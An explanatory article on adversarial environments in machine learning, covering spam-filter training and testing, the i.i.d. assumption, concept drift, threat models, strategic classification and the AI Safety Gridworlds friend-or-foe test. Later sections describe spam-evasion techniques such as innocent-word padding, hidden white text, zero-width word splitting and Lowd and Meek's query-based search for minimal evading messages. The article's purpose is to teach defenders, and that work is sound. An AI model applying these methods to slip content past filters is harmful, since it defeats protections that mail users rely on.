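# Adversarial environments: when a system's inputs are chosen by someone who wants it to fail

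## How a filter learns, and what it assumes about future inputs

In machine learning and computer security, an environment is adversarial when an opponent who gains from a system's errors chooses at least some of its inputs. Spammers are opponents of spam filters, and people who use stolen cards are opponents of banks' fraud detectors. A language model that reads web pages or email from strangers is in a similar position, since any of those strangers may have written text to mislead it. In a benign environment, the source of the inputs does not gain from the system's errors or adapt to cause them. Handwriting on envelopes is close to benign because people do not change how they write to make a sorting machine misread it.

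The usual way of building and testing a learned system relies on an assumption about future inputs that holds, at best, in benign environments. Spam filters are a good example. In the late 1990s, many commercial products let users write their own rules for blocking junk mail, but the junk kept changing, so the rules needed constant retuning. In 1998, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, proposed learning the rule from mail that people had already sorted.

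### Learning from labelled mail

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, here spam and legitimate mail. The defender, the party that builds, runs and updates the filter, starts with messages that someone has labelled by hand. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that fits these messages, which are called the training data.

A filter that fits its training data well may still fail on new messages. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a rule that memorises its examples. The equivalent for mail would be a filter that stores every training message and blocks only exact copies of the stored spam. It makes no mistakes on the training data but misses all new spam. This failure is called overfitting. To detect it, the defender trains the filter on some of the labelled messages and counts its errors on the rest, which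 are called held-out test data.

Sahami's group trained their filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on the 251 that arrived afterwards. For *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues assembled Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that Androutsopoulos had received. They split the collection into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

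Test data stay informative only as long as they don't influence the choice of filter. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a researcher who is unhappy with one method's test result, tries a second method, and keeps it because it does better on the same test set. The second result is biased because the researcher used the test set to choose the method.

### Two kinds of error

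A filter can let a spam message through, which is a false negative, or block a legitimate one, which is a false positive. For most users, false positives are much worse. A missed spam message is briefly irritating and takes a keystroke to delete, while a blocked message may be a job offer that the recipient never learns about. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who regarded false positives as "more like bugs" than as a measure of performance. Fawcett also reports an argument from the chief technology officer of a mail-filtering company that once a filter loses even a little legitimate mail, users have to start reading through the spam folder, which defeats the purpose of filtering.

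How much worse a false positive is than missed junk mail depends on what happens to blocked messages. A false positive is only a nuisance if the message goes to a low-priority folder, but the recipient loses the message if the server deletes it. In other settings, a miss is worse than a false alarm. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3 million Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. Calling is worthwhile once the chance of a fire reaches about one in 1,500, whereas Sahami's filter blocked a message only when it put the probability of junk above 99.9 per cent.

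Accuracy, the share of messages that a filter classifies correctly, doesn't show any of this. A filter that blocks nothing is 83 per cent accurate on Ling-Spam.

### Scoring a message word by word

Both groups used a method called naive Bayes. In its simplest form it reduces a message to a list of which words are present and which are absent, and ignores their order. Training is mostly counting. For each word the program works out the share of spam messages that contain it and the share of legitimate messages that contain it, and from these it computes the word's log-odds:

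log[P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The value is positive for a word that is more common in spam, negative for one more common in legitimate mail, and zero for one equally common in both. Words with values near zero are of little use, so Sahami's group kept only the 500 features that carried the most information about a message's class.

The filter uses Bayes' theorem to combine the words. The odds that a message is spam, given its words, equal the odds before the filter reads it, multiplied by one ratio for each word. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each word adds the logarithm of its ratio to a running total. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if words occur independently of one another within each class, which is the "naive" assumption. In real mail, "money" and "back" tend to appear together, so the filter counts nearly the same evidence twice. Its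 probabilities are therefore not very accurate, but it still sorts mail surprisingly well.

This example uses invented word frequencies. Ling-Spam has 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, so the total starts at log(481/2412), or −1.61 in natural logarithms.

| Word in the message | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 30% | 3% | +2.30 |
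| click | 24% | 1.2% | +3.00 |
| money | 20% | 4% | +1.61 |
| university | 2% | 20% | −2.30 |

The total is 3.00, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 that the message is spam. (A full calculation also adds a term, usually small, for each listed word that the message lacks.)

Whether odds of 20 to 1 are enough to block a message depends on how much worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to miss a spam. If the defender considers one lost legitimate message as bad as λ missed spams, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed λ. This is equivalent to the total exceeding log λ, or the probability of spam exceeding λ/(1+λ). The total must exceed 0 for λ = 1, 2.20 for λ = 9, and 6.91 for λ = 999, so the filter blocks the example message at the first two settings and delivers it at the third.

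Androutsopoulos and colleagues matched each of these three values to a different way of treating blocked mail. The results below are for their filter with all its text-processing options turned on.

| What happens to a blocked message | λ | Probability needed to block | Spam caught | Share of blocked mail that was spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender gets it back and must resend; nobody counts the sender's effort | 1 | 0.5 | 83% | 99.5% |
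| The same, but the sender's effort counts | 9 | 0.9 | 78% | 99.5% |
| The server deletes it | 999 | 0.999 | 63% | 100% |

The perfect score in the last row is fragile because it appeared only when the filter used exactly 300 words. A plainer version with the same λ caught 74 per cent of the spam, and 99.4 per cent of what it blocked was spam. Yet it was worse than having no filter by the group's measure, which counts each lost legitimate message as 999 missed spams. Those rates imply 126 missed spams and two lost legitimate messages, and the two losses alone count about four times as much as letting all 481 spams through. The group judged the filter unsafe wherever blocked mail is permanently deleted.

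### Independent draws from one distribution

These percentages describe old mail, so a defender who uses them to predict how the filter will perform on future mail has to assume something about the input distribution. This is the probability distribution that describes how often each possible input reaches the system. For labelled mail, it covers pairs of a message and its correct label. The assumption is that all training, test and future messages are drawn independently from the same distribution. Textbooks abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

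The assumption is modest in one respect, because it requires only that the distribution stay the same. The distribution can have any shape, and the defender doesn't need to know anything about it.

The assumption that messages are independent draws from one distribution is easy to confuse with the naive Bayes assumption about words. Dependence between words within a message makes the filter somewhat worse than it could be, and this shows up in the test results. But if the messages are not independent draws from one distribution, the test results themselves can be misleading.

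What the assumption buys is a guarantee with a number attached. Take a finished filter and n held-out messages, and write down 1 for each message that it misjudges and 0 for each that it gets right. The average of these numbers is the measured error rate. Under the assumption each number is an independent draw whose expected value is the true error rate, meaning the probability that the filter misjudges a fresh message. The problem is then the same as estimating the bias of a coin from n flips. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far such an average is likely to stray. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for sums, and for an average of zeros and ones it becomes

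P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 10,000 held-out messages, the chance that measured and true error differ by 2 percentage points or more is at most 2e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. A defender whose filter misjudges 3 per cent of the test messages can be fairly sure that its true error rate is below 5 per cent.

The bound depends heavily on n. With 1,000 messages, it is 0.90 for the same 2-point gap, which is too high to be useful. But 1,000 items are ample for detecting larger gaps. Lecture notes from RPI, an American university, show that the bound on the chance of overstating accuracy by 10 points is then about two in a billion. With the 251 test messages that Sahami's group had, even a 5-point gap has a bound of 0.57. False positive rates require many more messages because a defender may care about a tenth of a percentage point. By this formula,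 estimating the rate that precisely at the same confidence would take 4 million legitimate messages. Seldin derives sharper inequalities that need fewer messages when the errors vary little.

Reusing the test set weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. If the defender tries 100 filters on the same 10,000 messages and keeps the best, the chance that at least one of the 100 scores is off by 2 points or more can be up to 100 times the chance for a single filter, or about 0.07.

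This argument relies on the assumption twice. The exponential shrinkage requires the messages to be independent. If one campaign supplies 500 near-identical messages, the filter will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. Androutsopoulos's group therefore had a reason to leave out duplicate spam that arrived on the same day.

The other place is easier to overlook. Hoeffding's inequality relates the measured error to the expected error under the distribution that produced the test messages. We can treat that expected error as the error rate on future mail only by assuming that future mail comes from the same distribution. If that assumption is false, the figure of 0.0007 is still correct for the old mail but puts no limit on the error rate for new mail, and testing on ten million messages instead of ten thousand would not help.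 Seldin uses spam as an example of a problem in which nobody can assume that new messages come from the distribution that generated the old ones.

### Noise and change without an opponent

A filter can make many errors even in a benign environment. When the assumption holds, Hoeffding's inequality gives the defender only an accurate measurement of the error rate, which may be 30 per cent. Some of that error may be impossible to remove. As Androutsopoulos's group pointed out, a message is spam because someone mailed it blindly to thousands of people, not because of what it contains. The same conference announcement can be junk to one recipient and welcome to another, so no rule based only on the text can classify it correctly for both.

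The assumption can also fail when nobody is trying to break it. Seldin mentions a language model that is trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. He also mentions a program that predicts congestion on a network link. If engineers use the predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being true.

Mail itself also changes over time. Fawcett found that the daily share of spam in one user's mail ranged from 32 to 90 per cent within a single month. Over that range, a filter that always misses 20 per cent of spam and blocks 0.1 per cent of legitimate mail would have an overall error rate of anywhere from 6.5 to 18 per cent, with no change in the filter or in the wording of any message. Vocabulary changes too. The word "christmas" becomes much more common late in the year, and in April 2003 a wave of spam advertised playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men.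 After that wave, most of the words that had identified the campaign were no longer useful evidence of spam. Change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to the right answer, is called concept drift.

A spammer's choice of words may depend on which messages the filter blocks, while changes in the season or in what is for sale do not. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) start from this difference in *Adversarial Classification*, which they describe as the first systematic approach to the problem. They observe that nearly every data mining method assumes the data arise independently of anything the data miner does. In spam filtering and fraud detection, however, deploying the system causes the data to change.

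## What makes an environment adversarial

Deploying a system can change its data without making its environment adversarial. The congestion forecast is an example of what researchers call performative prediction, but the engineers who act on it gain nothing from its errors. An environment is adversarial when three conditions hold together:

- control: someone chooses at least some of the system's inputs;
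- gain: that person benefits when the system misjudges those inputs;
- aim: that person chooses the inputs with the system in view, and would choose differently if the system were different.

Dropping any of the conditions would make the definition too broad. A shopkeeper may gain when a rival's mail lands in spam folders, but has no control if the rival wrote the messages. A job applicant who avoids the word "free" so that a filter won't block the application has control and aim, but wants the filter to classify the application correctly. A swindler who has posted the same letter for twenty years and never heard of spam filters has control and gain but no aim, so a filter can learn that letter as it would learn any other kind of mail.

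### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Computer security had a name for this situation before machine learning did. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham (1995) described a network under an opponent's control as a computer that gives answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted this with the more common task of programming Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) explained that a program for Murphy's computer has to work despite random errors and mistakes, while a program for Satan's has to work despite an intelligent opponent who repeatedly tries to make it fail.

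One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows why the two tasks need different tests. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while its main computers were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number beside it. A man with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could write someone else's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and withdraw the other person's money. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to check every withdrawal online. Random damage from wear or stray magnets would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact, so the bank could have tested worn cards for years without finding the flaw.

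A defender can multiply the probabilities of independent random faults. If a component and its copy each fail once in 1,000 uses, both fail together about once in a million uses. But an opponent who has found an input that defeats the component can send it to both copies, and if the copies are identical, both will fail every time.

Such inputs can be hard to find even in very small programs. Denning and Sacco published a three-message protocol for distributing encryption keys in 1982, and nobody noticed its worst flaw until 1994. An attack on another protocol, which Needham had helped to design, went undiscovered for seventeen years.

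### What a threat model contains

A defender needs a threat model to say anything useful about an opponent. The model states what the opponent wants, knows and can change, and what resources the opponent has. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) presents one for attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter with public source code. A taxonomy of the same name from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes failures that no attacker caused, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

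The spammer's column below is based largely on work by Huang's group. The other column is a sketch of a simple case, someone who shops online with stolen card details.

| | Spammer | Card fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An advertisement reaches the inbox (a false negative) | The bank approves a purchase (a false negative) |
| Knowledge | How common filters work, and perhaps which words are usual in ordinary mail | Which purchases the bank has approved and which it has declined |
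| Reach | Every word of the message, but not the data that mail relays add on the way | What to buy, where, when and for how much, but not the cardholder's past purchases |
| Budget | The number of messages, and how much each can change before it stops selling anything | The number of cards, and the time before someone blocks each one |

Attackers differ in which errors they want a system to make. Most spammers want false negatives, where spam gets through the filter, but Huang's group describe a business owner who wants false positives, where a competitor's filter blocks orders from customers. Making the filter stricter hinders the spammer but helps the business owner, so a defender who hasn't settled which of them to expect can't tell whether it is an improvement.

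Much research assumes an opponent who wants to harm the classifier's accuracy in any way possible. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, argue that training against such an opponent makes classifiers needlessly conservative, because real opponents pursue goals of their own. A spammer, for example, gains nothing when a filter blocks legitimate email. Their method trains the classifier against every opponent whose incentives the defender considers possible. In their experiments, even mild knowledge of the opponent's incentives could help, though how much depended on the task.

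Huang's group assume that the opponent knows the learning algorithm, because they follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They are more willing to assume that the training messages stay private, and they also warn against assuming that the opponent knows everything.

An opponent's reach depends partly on whether they can influence the training data. An opponent who can only send messages to a finished filter is limited to evasion, which means changing an input so that the trained system misjudges it. If the defender retrains the filter on incoming mail, the same opponent can also try poisoning, which means feeding the system bad training data so that it learns the wrong rule.

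Adversaries are limited in two main ways. A spammer can write anything but can send only so many messages. Someone who wants to hide an attack from a program that monitors network traffic may be able to affect every data point, but only by a limited amount, because each data point is the total traffic in a period and other people contribute most of it.

### Noise, drift and adversarial drift

Random noise meets none of the three conditions. A sender who accidentally types "fre" hides a useful word from the filter, just as a spammer does by typing "fr3e", but nobody chose the typo. The filter's test messages already contain typos like this at the usual rate, so the measured error rate allows for them. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) does not count noise as drift, because the source of the data stays the same.

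Žliobaitė uses "source" to mean how common each class is and how often each possible input occurs within it. Mail can therefore drift in three ways: the share of spam can change, the wording of spam or legitimate messages can change, and the right answer for a given message can change, for instance when someone loses interest in a newsletter. Seasonal change counts as drift only if the defender can't predict it with certainty. Ice cream sales count, for example, because they peak every summer but the date depends on the weather.

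A system's inputs can change in ways that make it fail even when it has no opponent. After an earthquake, charities may send many appeals for donations, and a filter that learned the word "donate" from spam may block them. The charities choose what to write, but they want the filter to deliver their appeals and would have sent much the same ones whatever filter was in use.

Adversarial drift is concept drift that an opponent causes by reacting to the deployed system. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three marks that distinguish it:

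- only the malicious inputs change;
- the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed;
- the change is directed at making that classifier fail.

The dependence on the classifier is the most useful of these, because it suggests testing whether the inputs would have changed in the same way if the defender had deployed a different filter. If they would have, the drift is natural, however much damage it does. The restriction to malicious inputs is less dependable. Huang's group make the same assumption about outsiders but point out that insiders might alter legitimate data.

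The distinction affects how a defender looks for drift. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, most detection methods treat drift as independent of the classifier. An opponent who learns how the detection works can try to change the inputs in ways it misses.

Both kinds of drift usually occur together. Žliobaitė notes that spam changes because spammers are trying to get past filters, but also with the seasons and with what is popular to sell. The playing-card spam of April 2003 had both causes. Its senders were working against the filters, but the new words were about playing cards because of the war in Iraq.

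The type of application is a poor guide to whether an opponent is present. Žliobaitė's overview rates opponent activity as low in personal assistance and information, the category that includes spam filtering, but it also describes spammers as intelligent and adaptive. A defender has to check the conditions for the particular system.

### People who adapt without being opponents

Many people change their behaviour to suit a classifier without wanting it to fail. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that pupils' success at school is highly correlated with the number of books in their parents' home. If a school selected pupils by that number, parents could buy books and leave them unread in the attic. The paper calls this gaming and stresses that it need not be dishonest or against the rules.

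In one model, a jury publishes a classifier, and a contestant may then change the input at a known cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to the contestant and rejection −1, so the contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The jury wants its decisions to be right for the original inputs.

Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 101 books, and each extra book costs 0.02 on this scale. If the school publishes 101 as its cut-off, a family with 2 books can buy 99 more for 1.98 and get in. If it publishes 200 instead, a family with 101 books will still buy the 99 more it needs, but a family with 100 would have to spend 2.00 and doesn't bother. The school now admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but families with between 101 and 199 books have to buy books they won't read to get a place their child should have had anyway.

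Those families have control and aim but do not gain from an error, since admitting their children is the right decision. Hardt's group point out that there are almost always cases where both sides should do well, such as when a good student gets into a good college. The family with 2 books, however, benefits only if the school makes a mistake.

A spammer wants spam delivered, and delivering spam is always an error, so the spammer in effect wants the filter to fail. School applicants want to be admitted, which is an error only for those who should be rejected. Admissions is adversarial to the extent that such applicants are common and willing to game the system. The same mathematics can cover both situations. Hardt's group tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it did better than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

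### Planning for the worst when nobody is attacking

Engineers sometimes plan for an opponent they know they don't have. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) gives the example of an agent that learns in a simulator before acting in the real world. The simulator is inaccurate in unknown ways, so the agent can prepare by assuming that reality differs from the simulation in whatever way would hurt it most. Similarly, Anderson and Needham suggest that people who build fault-tolerant systems might imagine a "thoroughly wicked" computer.

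Using this planning method does not make the environment adversarial. In the real world, no one is searching for the simulator's weak points or changing the conditions once the agent has adapted to them. Surviving a fair sample of real conditions is therefore good evidence that the agent will survive similar ones in future, which would not be true if an opponent were choosing them.

### Hard cases

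A student who crams for an exam controls the answers and prepares with the exam in mind, but doesn't necessarily gain from an inaccurate mark. If cramming teaches the student the subject, a high mark is correct. If the student memorises model answers without understanding them and forgets them within a week, a high mark overstates what the student knows. The student gains from that error, which makes them the examiner's opponent.

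The same reasoning applies to a web publisher who tunes pages for a search engine. Writing an accurate title helps the engine rank the page where it belongs. Filling the page with popular but unrelated search terms helps the publisher only if the engine makes a mistake. A publisher may do both, so it makes more sense to classify individual changes as adversarial than to classify the publisher that way.

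A company may hire a tester to break its own system. If it pays for each flaw found, the tester meets all three conditions, and the environment is adversarial during the test. The company wants this because inputs from a cooperative source would reveal little about how the system would withstand an attack. It benefits because the tester reports the flaws instead of exploiting them. A tester on a flat fee only imitates an adversary, since they gain nothing from any particular error, but they may search just as hard, so the company can learn as much from them.

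The last case is a system that nobody has attacked yet. It has no opponent, so none of the conditions holds and its environment is benign for now. This may be because the rewards are low, not because the system is robust. In the terms of Hardt's model, an attack currently costs more than it would bring in, but that can change if the system starts to handle more money or someone publishes a cheap method of attack. Test results from before the change can't be used to predict it. It is useful for a threat model to identify who would gain from the system's errors, because this may be possible before anyone attacks.

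### Friend or foe

The "friend or foe" test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) varies the source of the inputs and keeps nearly everything else the same. It is one of the paper's simple tests for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The agent starts each round in a room with two boxes and has to guess which one contains a reward. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) describes the boxes as identical and compares the agent to a guard who must travel to whichever of two targets an attacker has picked.

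The test has three rooms, which differ in colour and in how the box holding the reward is chosen. In the white room, the choice is random. In the green room, a program called the friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, the foe makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is less likely to choose.

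Both programs keep a running estimate of the agent's habits that gives more weight to recent choices. Suppose the estimate starts at even odds and moves a fifth of the way towards each new choice. If the agent goes left three times, the estimated chance that it will go left next rises to 60, 68 and then 74 per cent. From the second round on, an agent that always goes left finds the reward every time in the green room, about half the time in the white room and never in the red room. The red room is adversarial because of the rule that fills its boxes. Any single round looks the same in all three rooms apart from the colour, with two boxes and a reward in one of them.

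In the green room, the agent should therefore pick a box and stick to it, and in the red room it should choose at random so that the foe cannot predict its choice. The foe's rule is fixed, however, so an agent that knew the rule and remembered its own choices could always go to the box it had favoured less. The agents in the experiment had no such memory, and Leike's group compared them with the best strategy available without it.

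The experimenters tested two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned to choose partly at random and came close to the best possible score in every room. Rainbow did well in the green room and, in most runs, in the white one. In the red room it learned to walk into a wall and wait for one of the random moves the algorithm makes to explore. This worked reasonably well while random moves were common, but the experimenters gradually reduced them to 1 per cent of all moves. At that rate a random step left or right comes about once in 200 moves, but a round lasts at most 100.

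The results probably overstate how well both algorithms perform, because the group discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The group also trained each agent in one room at a time, so no agent had to work out which kind of room it was in.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) repeated the test with language models that received only a text picture of the grid, their own position in it and the list of possible moves. Average scores ranged from 22 for GPT-4.1-mini to 38 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, out of a maximum of roughly 40. Each model has a single score for the whole test, so its performance against the foe can't be determined from these figures.

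The foe in the red room is a few lines of code and has nothing to gain. Ortega and Legg offer a definition that covers it, because they leave out motive and consider only how an environment reacts to the agent's strategy. Their example is a slot machine with two arms, called a bandit, that secretly places one reward behind one of the arms before each pull. A bandit that ignored the agent would put the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. A bandit that reacts changes these probabilities according to the formula

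P(z) = Q(z) × e^(βU(z)) / N

Here Q(z) is the original probability for arm z, U(z) is the agent's probability of pulling that arm, and N is the number that makes the results add up to 1. The sign of β determines whether the bandit helps or harms the agent, and the size of β determines how strongly the bandit reacts. If the agent is certain to pull arm 2 and β is −1, the weight of arm 2 falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × e^(−1), or 0.22, while the weight of arm 1 stays at 0.4. The reward is then behind arm 2 with probability 0.22/0.62, or 36 per cent.

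The formula gives these average success rates for the four bandits that Ortega and Legg studied:

| Bandit | β | Agent flips a coin | Agent pulls each arm 500 times in a fixed order | Agent always pulls arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Adversarial | −1 | 50% | 28% | 36% |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 50% | 13% | 17% |

An agent that flips a coin to choose an arm succeeds 50 per cent of the time with all of the bandits, so it can't tell them apart by its success rate. The rates differ only when the agent behaves predictably. Comparing its success rate under coin flips with its rate under a fixed order shows whether the bandit is reacting and in which direction, even though the agent pulls each arm about equally often in both cases.

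An agent can lose reward by wrongly assuming that a bandit is indifferent or by wrongly assuming that it is adversarial. Always pulling arm 2 is the best strategy against the indifferent bandit, but it succeeds only 17 per cent of the time against the very adversarial one. Flipping a coin to guard against an adversary is safe with every bandit, but with the friendly one the agent finds the reward 50 per cent of the time when it could have found it 80 per cent of the time.

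## Why the input distribution shifts once an opponent reacts

The adversarial bandit moves its reward away from the agent's favourite arm according to a fixed formula. Spammers and card thieves follow no formula, but a defender can still expect their inputs to change once a classifier is in use if four premises hold:

1. the opponent gains when the classifier makes an error;
2. the classifier misjudges some input that would still serve the opponent's purpose;
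3. the opponent can find such an input;
4. finding and using it costs the opponent less than the error brings in.

If all four conditions hold, an opponent who acts in their own interest will find such an input and send it. If the defender had deployed a different classifier, with different weaknesses, the opponent would have sent something else. The input distribution therefore depends on the classifier f, and we can write D(f) for the distribution of inputs that reach f after the opponent has reacted. The defender tested f on inputs from an older distribution, so a low error rate in that test puts no limit on the error rate under D(f).

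### A worked example

Suppose a spam filter blocks a message if its word scores add up to more than zero. A spammer's advertisement scores +5.0, but the spammer knows some innocent words that each lower the score by 1.5. Delivering the advertisement is worth 20 units to the spammer, and each added word reduces that value by 1 unit because padding makes the advertisement a little less effective.

| Innocent words added | Score | Result | Spammer's profit |
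|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.0 | blocked | 0 |
| 3 | +0.5 | blocked | −3 |
| 4 | −1.0 | delivered | 16 |
| 20 | −25.0 | delivered | 0 |

The spammer's best response is to add four words, but adding up to 20 would cost no more than delivery is worth. Twenty words lower a score by 30, so any message that scores under 30 before padding can get through.

Suppose the defender tested this filter on 10,000 old spam messages and it blocked 9,700 of them, all with scores under 30. The 3 per cent miss rate still holds for the old mail, but once every spammer pads their messages, the filter misses all of the spam.

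The false positive rate may not change at all, since people who write ordinary mail have no reason to react. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, use a measure of error that treats the two kinds of sender differently. Leaving out a term that penalises complicated classifiers, it is

adversarial risk of f = Σ loss(f, x) over legitimate x + Σ loss(f, O(f, x)) over malicious x

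Here O(f, x) is what the sender of x sends instead when faced with f. The ordinary measure has plain x in both sums.

The notation D(f) is adapted from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which covers every case in which deploying a model changes the data, whether or not anyone means harm. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) counts adversarial attacks as one such case. It also points out that in the basic theory, the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever the defender deployed before. Real opponents need time to learn, so the old error rate may still be accurate on the first day, and D(f) is best understood as the distribution that the inputs approach as opponents finish searching.

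### Opponents who don't bother

Many opponents benefit when filters make errors but care little about any particular filter. If a spammer's mail doesn't reach a small company, the spammer can write to other people. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that there are too few attackers for every target to have a persistent one. Even if two million people worked as cybercriminals, two billion internet users would outnumber them 1,000 to one. Most users ignore most security advice yet escape regular harm.

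Some spammers don't disguise their mail at all. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, reported on 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos collected over ten months. About 80 per cent used some trick to confuse filters, and the rest used none.

The objection is strongest for an unusual filter that protects a few people and weak for a large platform. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes attackers with ample funds and skilled full-time staff. The old error rate can also become useless even if only some opponents react. If the senders of half the spam in the example pad their messages and the rest change nothing, the miss rate rises from 3 per cent to 51.5 per cent. Lazy spammers can also copy a trick that someone else has found.

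A defender can discourage opponents by reducing what they gain from an error. Banks do this by reversing fraudulent transfers. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a thief with a stolen bank password therefore needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and forwards the money in a form that the bank can't reverse. Each mule can accept only one or two transfers before they start to bounce, so thieves are limited more by the supply of mules than by the supply of passwords. In the worked example, a spammer who earned only 3 units from a delivery would not spend 4 on padding, so the filter would have the same weakness but nobody would have a reason to exploit it.

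### Changes that would spoil the attack

An opponent can't change an input freely if the input still has to serve its purpose. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malicious software. The spammer could remove the link to get past a filter, but the message would then be pointless. If a classifier relied only on features that an attack can't do without, and no legitimate input had them, the second premise would be false.

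Spammers can change what a word-based filter processes with little change to what the reader sees. Graham-Cumming shows a message that advertises Viagra in visible text and also contains a friendly note from "Mom" about last night's dinner, in white letters on a white background. The filter counts the words in the note, but the reader sees only the advertisement, so the note barely reduces the advertisement's effect. Another trick splits a telltale word with a zero-width image, so the word looks intact on the screen but is broken up in the code that the filter processes.

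Spammers may be able to replace even a word that looks essential. Li and Vorobeychik criticise earlier models for measuring the difficulty of an attack by how many features it changes, since a spammer may lose very little by replacing a word with a synonym. A defender who believes that spammers need the word "free" should check whether "complimentary" attracts as many buyers.

One defence is to use features that are hard to fake. A spammer who wants people to visit a website has to give them a working address, and Graham-Cumming lists filtering messages by the addresses they link to among the most effective methods. Spammers responded by moving their sites to new hosts every day. They could still get through, but each campaign now needed new hosting as well as new wording.

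### Finding an input by asking the classifier

The argument also requires that the opponent can find an input that works. Dalvi's group assumed that the opponent knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic and asked how much an opponent could achieve by experimenting.

The opponent starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. The opponent can then query the filter by submitting any other message and learning whether the filter blocks it. A cost function measures how much worse each message is than the one the opponent would ideally send, and the opponent looks for the message with the lowest value that the filter delivers. This can be much easier than copying the filter, because the opponent needs only one good message and doesn't care what the filter does with most others.

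Lowd and Meek count an opponent as successful if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. They proved two results about linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as naive Bayes filters do.

The first result applies to features that can take any numerical value, with costs proportional to the size of each change. The opponent changes the blocked input into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the classifier's answer flips. The last feature changed must affect the score, so the opponent adjusts it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values until the input lies almost exactly on the threshold. From there, the opponent varies each of the other features until the answer flips again. A feature that needs only a small change has a large weight. Because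 scores and costs both add up across features, the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most effect per unit of cost. The opponent can use this method to get as close to the minimum cost as they like.

Features that are only present or absent, such as words, are harder to study this way, because the opponent can't move a word gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Yet an opponent can avoid the problem. Suppose that every word added or removed costs the same. The opponent starts with a message that the filter delivers and lists how it differs from the ideal spam. The opponent then repeats two steps for as long as the filter still delivers the result:

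- undo one of the differences;
- replace two of the differences with a single new one.

When neither step works any longer, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If fewer than half as many changes were enough, one of them would do more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the second step would have replaced those two with it.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. A simulated spammer who could use 23,000 dictionary words typically needed 23 changes to get a message past the naive Bayes filter and 10 for the maximum entropy filter. For more than half of the messages, the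 number of changes was at most 17 per cent above the minimum, and it was never more than 50 per cent above it.

The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Restricting the spammer to the 1,000 most common words reduced these to 25,000 and 10,000, but required a few more changes per message. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 28 per cent of maximum entropy runs that never started because the spammer couldn't find two messages that differed by one word and received different answers. Lowd and Meek thought that starting from another pair of messages would probably solve this.

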